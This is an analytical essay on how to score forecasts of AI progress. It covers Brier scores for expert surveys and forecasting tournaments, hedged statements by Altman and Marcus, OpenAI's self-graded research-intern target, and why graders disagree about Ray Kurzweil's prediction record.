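If the researchers were perfectly calibrated, the last column would be close to the first. They look too cautious about the milestones they thought unlikely, but the rounding exaggerates this. Levermore estimated that without rounding, they expected about nine of the 32 milestones to happen, and ten did. The last two rows cover only eight milestones, too few to show much about how well calibrated the researchers were at 50% and 90%.

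*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* gives an average Brier score of 0.21 in its published table, though another version of the post has 0.19. Most of the 0.21 comes from the six milestones that were counted as 10% likely and then happened, which score 0.81 each.

Whether 0.21 is good depends on the baseline.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The researchers | 0.21 |
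| Saying 31% every time, the share that happened | 0.21 |
| Saying 50% every time | 0.25 |
| Saying 10% every time | 0.26 |
| Shuffling the researchers' forecasts among the milestones, on average | 0.27 |
| Choosing each probability at random | 0.33 |

The researchers did better than someone who knew nothing and gave every milestone a 50% chance. They did almost exactly as well as someone who knew that 31% of the milestones would happen but not which ones, a demanding comparison because nobody could have known that share in 2016. The shuffled forecasts show that the researchers had some idea which milestones would come first. Levermore tried only one random shuffle, which scored 0.31. Comparing the researchers with that shuffle makes them look better than comparing them with the average over all possible shuffles.

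He also calculated that the researchers would have scored worse if all their dates had been 1.5 times further away (0.27) or 1.5 times closer (0.29), so their forecasts were not strongly biased toward optimism or caution overall. By his reading, AI progressed faster than they expected in writing text and code, and slower in games and robotics.

### Predicting what had already happened

In the summer of 2022 the survey's organizers put the same 32 questions to a new, larger group. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the two rounds and finds the 2016 answers astonishingly accurate and the 2022 answers poor. The clearest problem with the 2022 answers is that they gave future dates for some milestones AI had already reached. A program called Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, and three judges agreed that this met the survey's milestone of playing well enough to win the World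 Series of Poker. The median respondent in 2022 expected that milestone in 2027. The median was 2025 for grouping unfamiliar images into classes and for writing simple Python code, both of which AI had achieved in 2021.

Respondents may have assumed that a milestone on a list of future events must mean something harder than what AI had already done. Alexander tests this explanation on five other milestones, which the judges said ChatGPT met when it came out three months after the survey. AI hadn't publicly achieved these when people answered, but the median forecasts still put them four to ten years away. This makes confusion about the questions a less convincing explanation. Respondents might still have set a higher bar than the judges for, say, answering questions better than an expert.

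Alexander suspects that many respondents were expressing how hard a task sounded. A researcher who thinks a task is difficult but within reach may say "about six years" whatever the current date. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for the median milestone moved three years later, halfway between not moving at all and moving the full six years. If he is right, the good score for 2016 was partly luck, because AI happened to take about as long as sounded reasonable that year. A grader would need several rounds of a survey to tell.

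### The wording of the question

The first survey, in 2016, also had a gap between tasks and occupations. The median date for machines that could do every task was 2061, and for every occupation it was 2138. If both became possible in 2070, a grader could report that AI researchers had been nine years too early or 68 years too late, depending on which question the grader chose.

Forecasts of the same event can differ depending on how the question is asked. In the 2016 survey, some questions fixed the probability ("In how many years is there a 50% chance?") and others fixed the date ("How likely is it within ten years?"). For AI composing a top-forty song, the median answer to the first kind of question was ten years, so the median answer to the second should have been 50%, but it was 27.5%.

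| Answer for a top-forty song within ten years | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 27.5% | 0.53 | 0.08 |

The organizers said people consistently gave later forecasts when the question fixed the date. Levermore sampled ten milestones and found this pattern for five, no difference for three, and the opposite for two. He scored only the answers to questions that fixed the probability, so the other answers might have received a different grade. It makes sense to score each set separately and report both results.

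### Fast events resolve first

Alexander also counts nine milestones that came earlier than the 2022 respondents expected and none that came later. He wrote in 2023, and the earliest median date in the survey was 2024, so no milestone could have been late yet. His better evidence is that the respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. If the respondents had been well calibrated, at most about three of the 32 milestones should have come that early.

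The same thing can happen with any question that closes as soon as the event happens. Suppose perfectly calibrated forecasters give each of 100 events a 40% chance of happening by the end of 2030. By the end of 2027, 20 of the events have happened and their questions have resolved as "yes". The other 80 questions stay open because nobody can answer "no" before the deadline.

| When the grader looks | Resolved | Happened | Average Brier score |
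|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 20 | 20 | 0.36 |
| End of 2030 | 100 | 40 | 0.24 |

In 2027, everything the forecasters called 40% likely seems to have come true, so they seem to have badly underestimated progress. Three years later, the same forecasts look perfect. A grader can avoid this problem by waiting until a whole group of questions falls due, or by scoring every event on its forecast chance of happening by one chosen date, as Levermore did. Questions about a quantity on a fixed date, such as the best score on a test on December 31, don't have this problem, because high and low answers become known at the same time.

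### Forecasting tournaments

Tournaments ask for numerical forecasts on precise questions and usually give people a reason to try hard. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from the forecasting site Metaculus, with prize money. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved unambiguously. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyzes the site's combined forecasts for those 69.

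Most of the questions were about a quantity, so forecasters spread their probability over a range of values. Metaculus scored these forecasts on a logarithmic scale. Higher scores are better, and a forecast that treats every value in the range as equally likely gets 0. The average score on the AI questions was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on the site, and about 70% of the forecasts scored above 0. The crowd therefore did better than chance, but by less than usual, possibly because the AI questions were harder.

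Overall, the forecasts did not clearly lean toward optimism or caution, because opposite errors canceled out. Forecasters underestimated scores on AI benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the value of technology companies, though this could have been chance. Prieto doubts that all of these measures track AI progress. For example, some of the computing questions were about the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers in a half-year may depend on conference deadlines.

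The 42 remaining questions could change these results. Questions with short horizons resolve sooner, and Prieto notes that most of the forecasts he scored came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after. The 69 questions he scored are a fair test of forecasts for that period but a poor guide to how well the crowd predicted later years.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament between June and October 2022 with 169 people, including superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Language models did much better than forecast on three benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, according to the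 institute's post *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

According to a machine-written summary on the site Longterm Wiki, superforecasters gave the AI results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. If those figures are right, the experts' average was about two and a half times the superforecasters', a slightly larger ratio than that of Yudkowsky's probability to Christiano's. Results on several benchmarks should count for more than the result of one Olympiad, but not in proportion to their number, because the same improvement in language models raised all the scores.

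### The survey about 2025

The forecasters who best predicted benchmark results already expected fast progress. AI Digest surveyed 421 people around the start of 2025, recruiting them mainly through its newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
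|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
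| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasts for benchmarks were fairly good, with one clear overestimate and two underestimates. The largest error was on revenue, which was nearly double the forecast. Part of that error arose because the survey's starting figure was from August 2024, and the true figure by December was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the December figure, which was at the high end of the reasoning people gave, would have produced a forecast of only $19.2 billion. The respondents overestimated public concern. So people who expect AI to change the world soon can still underestimate one of its effects while overestimating another.

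Forecasters in the survey also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. A fourth question, about persuasion, became void when the company dropped the category. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, with an average of 0.26. That is slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% each time, although two of the three medians were above 50%. The difference means little because there were only three questions and they were related.

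For the questions about quantities, some respondents gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. About 77% of the roughly 900 ranges did, close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated respondents. The share varied by question, from 87% for SWE-bench Verified to 58% for revenue. All the ranges for one question are checked against the same answer, so 900 ranges over seven questions are much weaker evidence of calibration than 900 ranges for 900 different questions.

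### Experts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of experts, which gave the conditional 2050 date for AGI, also makes short-term forecasts. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) said recent benchmark results suggested that the panel's median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The benchmark forecasts in the institute's 2022 tournament erred in the same direction.

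A review before the deadline will also find forecasts that are too low before it finds those that are too high. A new model can exceed a year-end forecast in June, but nobody can be sure that a forecast is too high until December. The institute's finding is still worth taking seriously, especially after the earlier results, but reviewers should wait to judge the size of the error until all the forecasts made at the same time are due.

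One such forecast can be scored at the end of 2026. In April and May, the panel forecast the longest software task that an AI would complete 80% of the time on METR's tests by then. The starting figure was 1.5 hours, and Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for the experts, 3.5 for the superforecasters and 3 for the public. If the length doubled every four months, it would reach about 6 hours, and all three medians would be too low. Proper scoring would also require the probabilities each person gave to other lengths, because an expert who said 3.4 hours but gave 6 hours a 30% chance would then deserve a better score than one who had ruled it out.

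## When is a statement a slogan or a goal instead of a forecast?

The panelists who forecast task lengths on METR's tests answered a question that specified the event, the date and the unit of measurement. Many of the best-known statements about the future of AI come from interviews, blog posts and headlines, and some of them were never forecasts. A grader can sort them by asking whether each one names an event and a date, whether its author could say what would show it wrong, and whether it reports what the author expects to happen or what they intend to do.

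A slogan is worded like a prediction but gives no event or date specific enough to check. A goal often gives both, but it states an intention. Altman's (2025) blog post about OpenAI's first nine years, *Reflections*, contains slogans, intentions and at least one forecast.

| What Altman wrote | Kind of statement |
|---|---|
| "We are now confident we know how to build AGI" | A claim about the present |
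| "in the next few years, everyone will see what we see" | A slogan, with a rough date but no event |
| "With superintelligence, we can do anything else" | A slogan, with neither |
| "committed to continuing to advance our thinking on safety" | An intention |
| "someday I'll be retired at our ranch watching the plants grow" | A daydream |
| "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | A forecast with a hedge |

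The grammar is a poor guide. Someone who searched the post for the word "will" would find the first slogan and miss the forecast.

Headlines often turn a checkable remark into a slogan. OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, said that in 2025 ChatGPT would begin doing things in the real world for its users, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* quotes the news site Axios's summary of Weil's remarks as "2025 is the year of AI agents." A grader can check whether ChatGPT booked hotel rooms in 2025, but can't check whether 2025 was "the year of AI agents." Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, preferred "Decade of the Agent", which is also a slogan but covers ten years instead of one.

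Some jokes look more precise than slogans. McCarthy's "five to 500 years", from 1977, gives a time range for an event, but he was joking about how little anyone knew. A grader who scored it as a forecast couldn't mark it wrong until 2477.

Warnings are harder to sort, because they can be forecasts, slogans or advice. The educator Sal Khan wrote that AI will displace workers "at a scale many people don't yet realize", according to Newport. The warning has no date, and its scale is relative to what people realize, so it could come true just because people became more complacent. Other warnings are about a small chance of something very bad. If someone gives a disaster a 10% chance and it doesn't happen, that is what they expected, and their Brier score is a good 0.01.

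### Agents that "may" join the workforce

Altman began his forecast with "We believe" and wrote that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" in 2025, and that they might "materially change" what companies produce. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

Some news coverage dropped the "may" from Altman's prediction almost at once. VentureBeat (2025) printed his sentence in full, but its subheading read that agents "will join the workforce this year". NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025) made the same change and also printed the original. The headline of an Inc article by Sherry (2025), *Sam Altman Says AI Agents Will Transform the Workforce in 2025*, was firmer than the article's text, where 2025 "could be the year". Fortune (2025) kept the "may". The public scorecard AI Forecast Ledger, in *Every AI forecast, graded against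 reality* (2026), lists the prediction without the "may", as "AI agents join the workforce in 2025", and marks it as missed.

Here is the full record.

| Entry | Altman on agents, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Original words and source | The sentence quoted in part above; Altman's own blog, January 2025 |
| Event | Agents start doing employees' work, and this materially changes what companies produce |
| Horizon | The end of 2025 |
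| Conditions | None stated |
| Confidence | "We believe that … we may"; no number |
| Verdict | Depends on the reading |

The evidence on company output is thin. Agents did become useful to programmers in 2025, which supports the forecast. Anthropic first released the coding agent Claude Code that February, and OpenAI released its Codex agent that spring, though Newport writes as if both had worked well in earlier years. Anthropic's employees reported a 20–40% speedup, which would be a material change for a software company if accurate.

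Newport, however, reports that nothing comparable appeared for other kinds of work. In one test, ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate site. His post gives examples like this but no measurements of output. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) provides better evidence. It disclosed that the company's median researcher was using coding agents "only in modest amounts" at the start of the year. OpenAI's researchers had early access to the best agents and good reason to try them. If they were barely using agents by the deadline, agents can't have changed much at an ordinary company.

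| Reading | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Agents might join the workforce and change output in 2025 (the original) | No score, because "may" gives no probability |
| The first agents will do some real work | True, in programming |
| They will materially change output at some companies | Unsettled; plausible for a few software companies |
| They will materially change output at companies in general | A miss |

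Most people who call the forecast a failure have the last reading in mind. Altman's word "first" fits the narrower readings better.

How much the "may" should protect Altman depends on the probability he meant. If he meant 30%, he would score 0.09 for an event that didn't happen, and if he meant 60%, he would score 0.36. Without the "may", the prediction would score 1, the worst possible. Newport calls the sentence a "bold prediction" and thinks Altman meant it. The head of a company that sells agents doesn't write "We believe" to mention a remote possibility. He also stood to gain from the hedge, since he could take credit if agents transformed companies and point to the "may" if they didn't. Most people would have called Altman right if they had, so he should take some of the blame for a miss. But nobody can say how much without knowing the probability he meant, and it would be wrong to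 score him as if he had said 100%.

AI Forecast Ledger counts Yudkowsky's 16% forecast of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad as its only hit, even though he thought it would probably not happen. It also counts a miss against a man who said that another event might happen. It left out the confidence entry both times.

### Marcus and the wall

In 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of deep learning, published an article in Nautilus titled *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. The title is a slogan, because it gives no date and "hitting a wall" is a metaphor. Marcus doesn't forecast anywhere in the article that deep learning is about to stop improving. If he had, he would have been wrong. A reader of his newsletter pointed out that GPT-4, a significant advance over GPT-3, arrived only a year later, and AI won Olympiad gold in 2025.

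The sentence closest in meaning to the title is about scaling, or making models larger and training them on more data. Marcus wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits" and were "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". Diminishing returns are much less severe than a wall, because each increase in size still brings some improvement. His evidence was that larger models had begun to falter on some measures, such as truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

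Models have since become far better at reasoning, which counts against the claim if it was about deep learning as a whole. The narrower claim about scaling is harder to judge, because companies changed their methods as well as the size of their models. Altman wrote in *Reflections* that the field had moved to a "next paradigm of models that can do complex reasoning". Those models are still large neural networks, but they aren't simply bigger versions of GPT-3. The title is best judged wrong if taken literally, and the claim about scaling alone is unsettled.

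Several of the article's other claims describe AI at the time it was written. Marcus and a colleague had given GPT-3 a story about someone who adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and in the model's continuation the person drinks the mixture and dies. He concluded that GPT-3 couldn't reason about "the most basic everyday phenomena" or combine information from simple web searches. Later models' abilities can't make these claims false, just as Mac Hack's play didn't make Dreyfus's description of earlier chess programs false. The claim about web searches was doubtful even when he made it, because by December 2021 OpenAI had trained a version of GPT-3 to look things up online.

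The article does contain a forecast, though without a date. Marcus thought it "very likely" that researchers would need to return to symbols, meaning explicit codes that a program manipulates by rules, and combine them with deep learning. Whether this came true depends on what counts as a combination. He counted DeepMind's Go program because it used a classical search method alongside its neural networks. By that standard, a language model that writes and runs programs might count too, which would support his forecast. But DeepMind's gold-medal system of 2025 did its mathematics in ordinary language, whereas the system that had reached silver a year earlier relied on a formal language for proofs. Marcus could have prevented the dispute by naming a task that deep learning would never manage without symbols.

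Marcus has also restated the article's claim more firmly. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he said it was "about why scaling wouldn't get us to AGI". That claim should have its own record, dated to the interview. Earlier, in the 2018 paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, he wrote that the technique "may well be approaching a wall", much as he had anticipated in 2012. He gave no date for reaching the wall, so ten years without hitting one would not prove him wrong.

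Marcus was less careful with other people's dates. He opens his article with Hinton's forecast about radiologists but leaves out "It might be ten years". He then objects that by 2022 "not a single radiologist has been replaced", though Hinton hadn't predicted that any would be by then.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 OpenAI said it was aiming for an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025) quotes Altman as adding, "We may totally fail at this goal". Others made it sound more like a forecast. Bellan (2025), in *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, reported that the company was "tracking toward" the intern, and a journalist at The Information called it a "very specific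 prediction".

A company that misses a target needn't have misjudged its chances. Suppose it sets ten goals, each with a 30% chance of success, because reaching three would pay for all ten. It then misses seven. If a grader treats the goals as forecasts made with certainty, the Brier score is 0.70, which is very poor. If the company had published its 30% each time, the score would be 0.21 and its calibration would be perfect. Reaching a target is also weak evidence of foresight, because the company could move staff and computers to the project until it succeeded. So the main things to find out about a target are whether the company met it, who decided that, and whether the definition of success changed.

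OpenAI declared its intern target met on September 6, 2026, citing "our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person a few days. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) had already reported the few-days criterion in March, so OpenAI didn't invent that part at the deadline. But "can" doesn't specify a success rate, and "under human direction" doesn't limit how much help the system may have.

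OpenAI's figures leave some doubt about both points. More than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks its agents completed needed at least one human intervention. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports the success rates for work without help that OpenAI published in November.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
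|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Three working days are 24 hours, at least three times as long as any task in the table. If unaided agents fail most tasks that take up to a day, they presumably fail most tasks that take three. They may still complete a good share of these with help, which the definition allows. The rates are also rough. In the September report, an AI classifier judged whether tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. OpenAI also warned in November that some of the improvement might come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate.

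Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. One would expect a human intern's performance to vary less across types of work, so "intern" is a loose comparison whether or not the prediction is judged right.

OpenAI's researchers think highly of the agents. Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest model to a 2024 model plus a mid-career engineer's help. They work for the company, but they would also suffer from a bad assistant, so their preference is some evidence that the agents are useful.

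Outside evidence is much weaker. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had met the goal "according to its own metrics". Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) observed that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. Epoch AI's index of general AI capabilities offers an independent comparison. The leading models gained about 14 points a year on it after late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). This supports OpenAI's account of steady progress but doesn't show that its agents can do an intern's job.

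For now, the verdict should be "met, by OpenAI's own account". An outside group could test the claim by collecting, say, fifty research tasks that each took a skilled person about three days. The group would give the agents these tasks with a fixed amount of human help, and reviewers would compare the results with those of real interns without knowing which were which. The group would have to choose the pass mark before the test.

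The 2028 target needs to be written down before its deadline, because OpenAI has described it in two ways. OpenAI originally announced it as a "true automated AI researcher." In another statement of its goals, OpenAI said it believed internally that by March 2028 it "may have a significant fraction of our research being done by AI systems" alongside its staff. This second version is a hedged forecast of something much easier. In August 2026 OpenAI's agents were already running for 3.1 workdays for every day of human work, so someone could argue that the easier version had come true before the intern was announced.

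### What to do with statements that nobody can score

Many statements still can't be scored. In his Open Philanthropy study of old forecasts, Muehlhauser cites a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. The dates are clear, but the forecaster didn't say how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Muehlhauser sensibly suggests that a grader can still score a vague statement if every reasonable reading of it is true, or if every one is false.

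People who keep scorecards disagree about how to score the rest. The simplest policy is to leave these statements out, but this rewards vagueness. A commentator can make two safe forecasts and fifty slogans and still have a perfect record. Counting the statements as failures removes that reward, but the grader then has to invent an event for the forecaster to have missed, as happened when Altman's "may" became "will". It also punishes people for admitting that they aren't sure. Some vagueness is also hard to avoid. Muehlhauser points out that making a long-range forecast precise takes skill and effort, and that what a grant-maker most needs to know is often nearly impossible to state precisely.

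Unscorable statements would be better reported separately, along with their share of the total. For example, two hypothetical commentators each made 20 predictions.

| | Nina | Oscar |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 10 | 3 |
| Wrong | 8 | 1 |
| Unscorable | 2 | 16 |
| Success rate, leaving out the unscorable | 56% | 75% |
| Success rate, counting the unscorable as wrong | 50% | 15% |
| Unscorable share | 10% | 80% |

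Oscar beats Nina easily under the first policy and loses badly under the second. The separate category lets a reader see that his 75% rests on four predictions. If the 16 unscorable ones could be settled, his true rate could be anywhere from 15% to 95%, while Nina's would be between 50% and 60%. The share of unscorable predictions matters especially for someone like the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has made many predictions, some of them vague.

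Existing lists only partly separate forecasts from slogans and goals. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) labels each of its 23 entries with high, medium or low confidence, and notes that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had framed his as a goal. The labels are useful, but the list still counts every entry as a miss, including Zuckerberg's goal. It also misstates the view of its one pessimist, Dreyfus, by saying he argued that computers couldn't play competent chess. AI Forecast Ledger has categories for hits, misses and open forecasts, but none for statements that can't be scored. It reports a success rate of one in five. Moving Altman's sentence to an unscorable category would change the rate to one in four, with one of the 11 entries unscorable.

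A biased grader could excuse a friend's failed predictions by classifying them as slogans or goals. The best protection is to classify the statements before looking at the outcomes and to publish the list so that other people can object. Targets and jokes should be left out of the total because they weren't meant as forecasts. Hedged statements that give a probability should be scored as forecasts, since a 20% probability is as easy to score as a 90% one.

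The share of unscorable statements also depends on how the grader divides up the text. Altman's sentence could count as one prediction or as two, one about agents joining the workforce and one about output. A grader will also find more slogans in interviews than in survey answers, even from the same person, so the shares are comparable only between people whose statements came from similar sources.

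## Why do graders of the same predictions disagree?

Counting Altman's sentence as two predictions instead of one adds only one entry to his record. Such choices matter much more for the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains hundreds of predictions sorted by decade. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 86% of them right. Other graders have put his success rate at a little under half, about a quarter, and 7%.

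### Which predictions?

Those figures don't all describe the same predictions. Kurzweil got 86% by counting 147 predictions, of which he called 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct". He counted another 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010) reports that earlier in 2010 he had told a critic that the book made 108 predictions for 2009, of which 89 were entirely correct and 13 essentially correct. Together, those two groups make up 94% of the 108. The book hadn't changed, so he must have divided its text into predictions differently.

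In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them. In 2020 he did the same with 105 statements about 2019. Dan Luu's review of futurists used a Wikipedia list of predictions from several of Kurzweil's books, due between 1985 and 2019.

| Grader | Predictions | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% |
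| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | 42% |
| A second group of volunteers | The same 172 | 30% |
| Armstrong's raters in 2020 | 105 statements for 2019 | 24% |
| Luu | 59 from Wikipedia, due 1985 to 2019 | 7% |

"Right" includes "essentially correct" in Kurzweil's rows and "weakly true" in the volunteers' rows.

Only the first four rows cover the same part of the same book, so the drop from 86% to 42% or 30% is a real disagreement between graders. The drop from 42% to 24% is mostly because Kurzweil's twenty-year predictions were less accurate than his ten-year ones.

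Luu's 7% and the 86% are scores for different sets of predictions. The 86% was for 2009 alone, while much of the Wikipedia list Luu graded is about 2019. The two are easy to confuse because Luu was answering Peter Diamandis, Kurzweil's co-founder at Singularity University, who had cited the list in support of the 86%. Luu showed that the list doesn't support Diamandis's claim, but not that 93% of the 147 predictions were wrong.

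### Armstrong's method

Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* reports that 18 people volunteered to rate the 2009 predictions and 9 delivered ratings. Each volunteer worked through the 172 statements in a different random order, so that people who stopped early wouldn't all skip the same ones. They rated each statement as 1 (true), 2 (weakly true), 3 (cannot decide), 4 (weakly false) or 5 (false). A separate group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, rated the same statements.

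In 2020, 34 people returned ratings, and 24 of them rated all 105 statements. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, 12% of the ratings were true, 12% weakly true, 10% cannot decide, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

| Share of ratings | 2009, Armstrong's volunteers | 2009, Youtopia | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or weakly true | 42% | 30% | 24% |
| Cannot decide | 12% | 13% | 10% |
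| False or weakly false | 46% | 57% | 67% |

(The last column adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

The first two columns differ by 12 percentage points, although neither group had any stake in Kurzweil's reputation. Before he recruited volunteers, Armstrong picked ten of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 at random, some of them several sentences long, and judged five at least partly true. A reader who rated the same ten put the number at two. The reader thought their ratings differed mainly because Armstrong gave a "weakly true" when most of a prediction was right, while the reader required every part to be right.

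### One statement or several?

If a grader first splits the text into small pieces, it matters less whether every part has to be right. One of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 was that "intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel", though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong split this into two statements. A volunteer who commented on *Assessing Kurzweil* had marked the first false and the second true, and wondered whether the second deserved any credit. With those marks, the prediction scores one out of two when graded as two statements, but zero when graded as a single statement that must be right in every part.

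One of Kurzweil's predictions about privacy also seems to have received different grades because of how a Wikipedia editor grouped the sentences. In Armstrong's set for 2019, one statement says that people try to protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption, but that privacy remains a major political issue. The raters judged it the second most accurate of the 105. The Wikipedia list seems to have a shorter version of the same prediction, but combines it in one entry with a claim that cameras and sensors monitor public places everywhere and record everything permanently. Luu marked the whole entry wrong because the claim about monitoring was true of only some places in some countries.

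In another entry, Kurzweil wrote that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms are in wide use" by 2019. Genetic algorithms, which improve programs by imitating evolution, never became nearly as important as neural networks. Luu marked the entry wrong because the word "and" requires both parts to be true. A commenter on Armstrong's post thought Kurzweil deserved credit for the neural networks, since most people in 1999 would have dismissed the idea. Luu is logically right, but his verdict leaves out the part about neural networks, which is more interesting.

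Splitting a prediction into separate statements can also lower a forecaster's score. The 2020 raters were unanimous on five statements, all of which they called false, and all five were about virtual reality or lifelike projections of people. Kurzweil's one large mistake about how fast that technology would develop was therefore counted at least five times.

### How common is "common"?

Graders who agree on how to divide the text may still read the words differently. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct because people carried smartphones in their pockets and clipped music players to their sleeves, and he cited a line of jackets with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets. Most people would say a phone in a pocket is not embedded in the jacket.

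Kurzweil also predicted that three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits in layers, would be "commonly used". Early in 2010 he defended this by saying that many or even most chips being made were three-dimensional. IEEE Spectrum replied that they were a niche product, and cited a market survey's forecast that they would make up only about 6% of the market for non-memory chips by 2015. In October Kurzweil conceded that they were "not yet commonly used in all chips" but said that they were the majority in two categories, image sensors and tiny mechanical devices, and he still counted the prediction as true. By then the two sides agreed on most of the facts, but not on whether chips that are common in two categories count as "commonly used".

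Kurzweil was also lenient about dates. He counted 12 predictions as "essentially correct" because he expected them to come true within a year or two, which he thought was close enough for a book that sorted its predictions by decade. Without those 12, his score would still be 78%, so this leniency explains only 8 of the 44 percentage points between his score and that of Armstrong's volunteers. Most of the rest must come from how he divided the text into predictions, how he interpreted their wording and what he believed about the technology of 2009.

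He predicted in 1999 that by 2019 cochlear implants, electronic devices that let some deaf people hear, would be very effective and "widely used". That last phrase divided the raters. The most common rating was "true", but many raters chose "weakly false" or "false", and the average was about 2.5. Luu rated the prediction "Yes?" and added that it was arguably already true in 1999.

Suppose that hospitals in 80 countries fit the implants, that half the deaf children in rich countries have one, and that 3% of the people worldwide who could benefit have one. These figures are invented, but graders who agreed on all three could still disagree about whether the prediction was right.

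| What "widely used" means to the rater | Rating |
|---|---|
| Hospitals in many countries fit them routinely | True |
| They are common among some large group of deaf people | Weakly true |
| Most people who could benefit have one | False |

Here is an invented set of 34 ratings with roughly the pattern of the real ones.

| Rating | 1, true | 2, weakly true | 3, cannot decide | 4, weakly false | 5, false |
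|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 14 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 5 |

The most frequent rating is "true", the median is "weakly true", and the mean is 2.5, halfway between "weakly true" and "cannot decide". Only two of the 34 raters couldn't decide. Most of the others had firm answers but were answering different questions, so the mean makes the group look more unsure than it was.

### Karnofsky and Luu

These choices matter because people use Kurzweil's record to argue about forecasts made today. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky wanted to show that past forecasters hadn't done badly enough to justify ignoring long-range forecasts about AI. He noted that Armstrong's assessment for 2009 rated about as many predictions true or weakly true as false or weakly false. For 2019, almost three times as many were rated false or weakly false as true or weakly true. Karnofsky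 called Kurzweil's record something between "mediocre" and "fine".

Luu accused Karnofsky of rounding up twice, first by counting "weakly true" as a success. Luu argued that a statement graded anything other than "true" is false as written. This rule is sensible for precise forecasts. If someone predicts that a machine will score 90% and it scores 88%, the forecast was close but false. The rule works less well for Kurzweil's statements, because a rater may choose "weakly true" for a claim that is true on one reading and false on another. A critic of Luu's review added that the rule treats an event predicted fifty years ahead that happens one year late the same as one that never happens.

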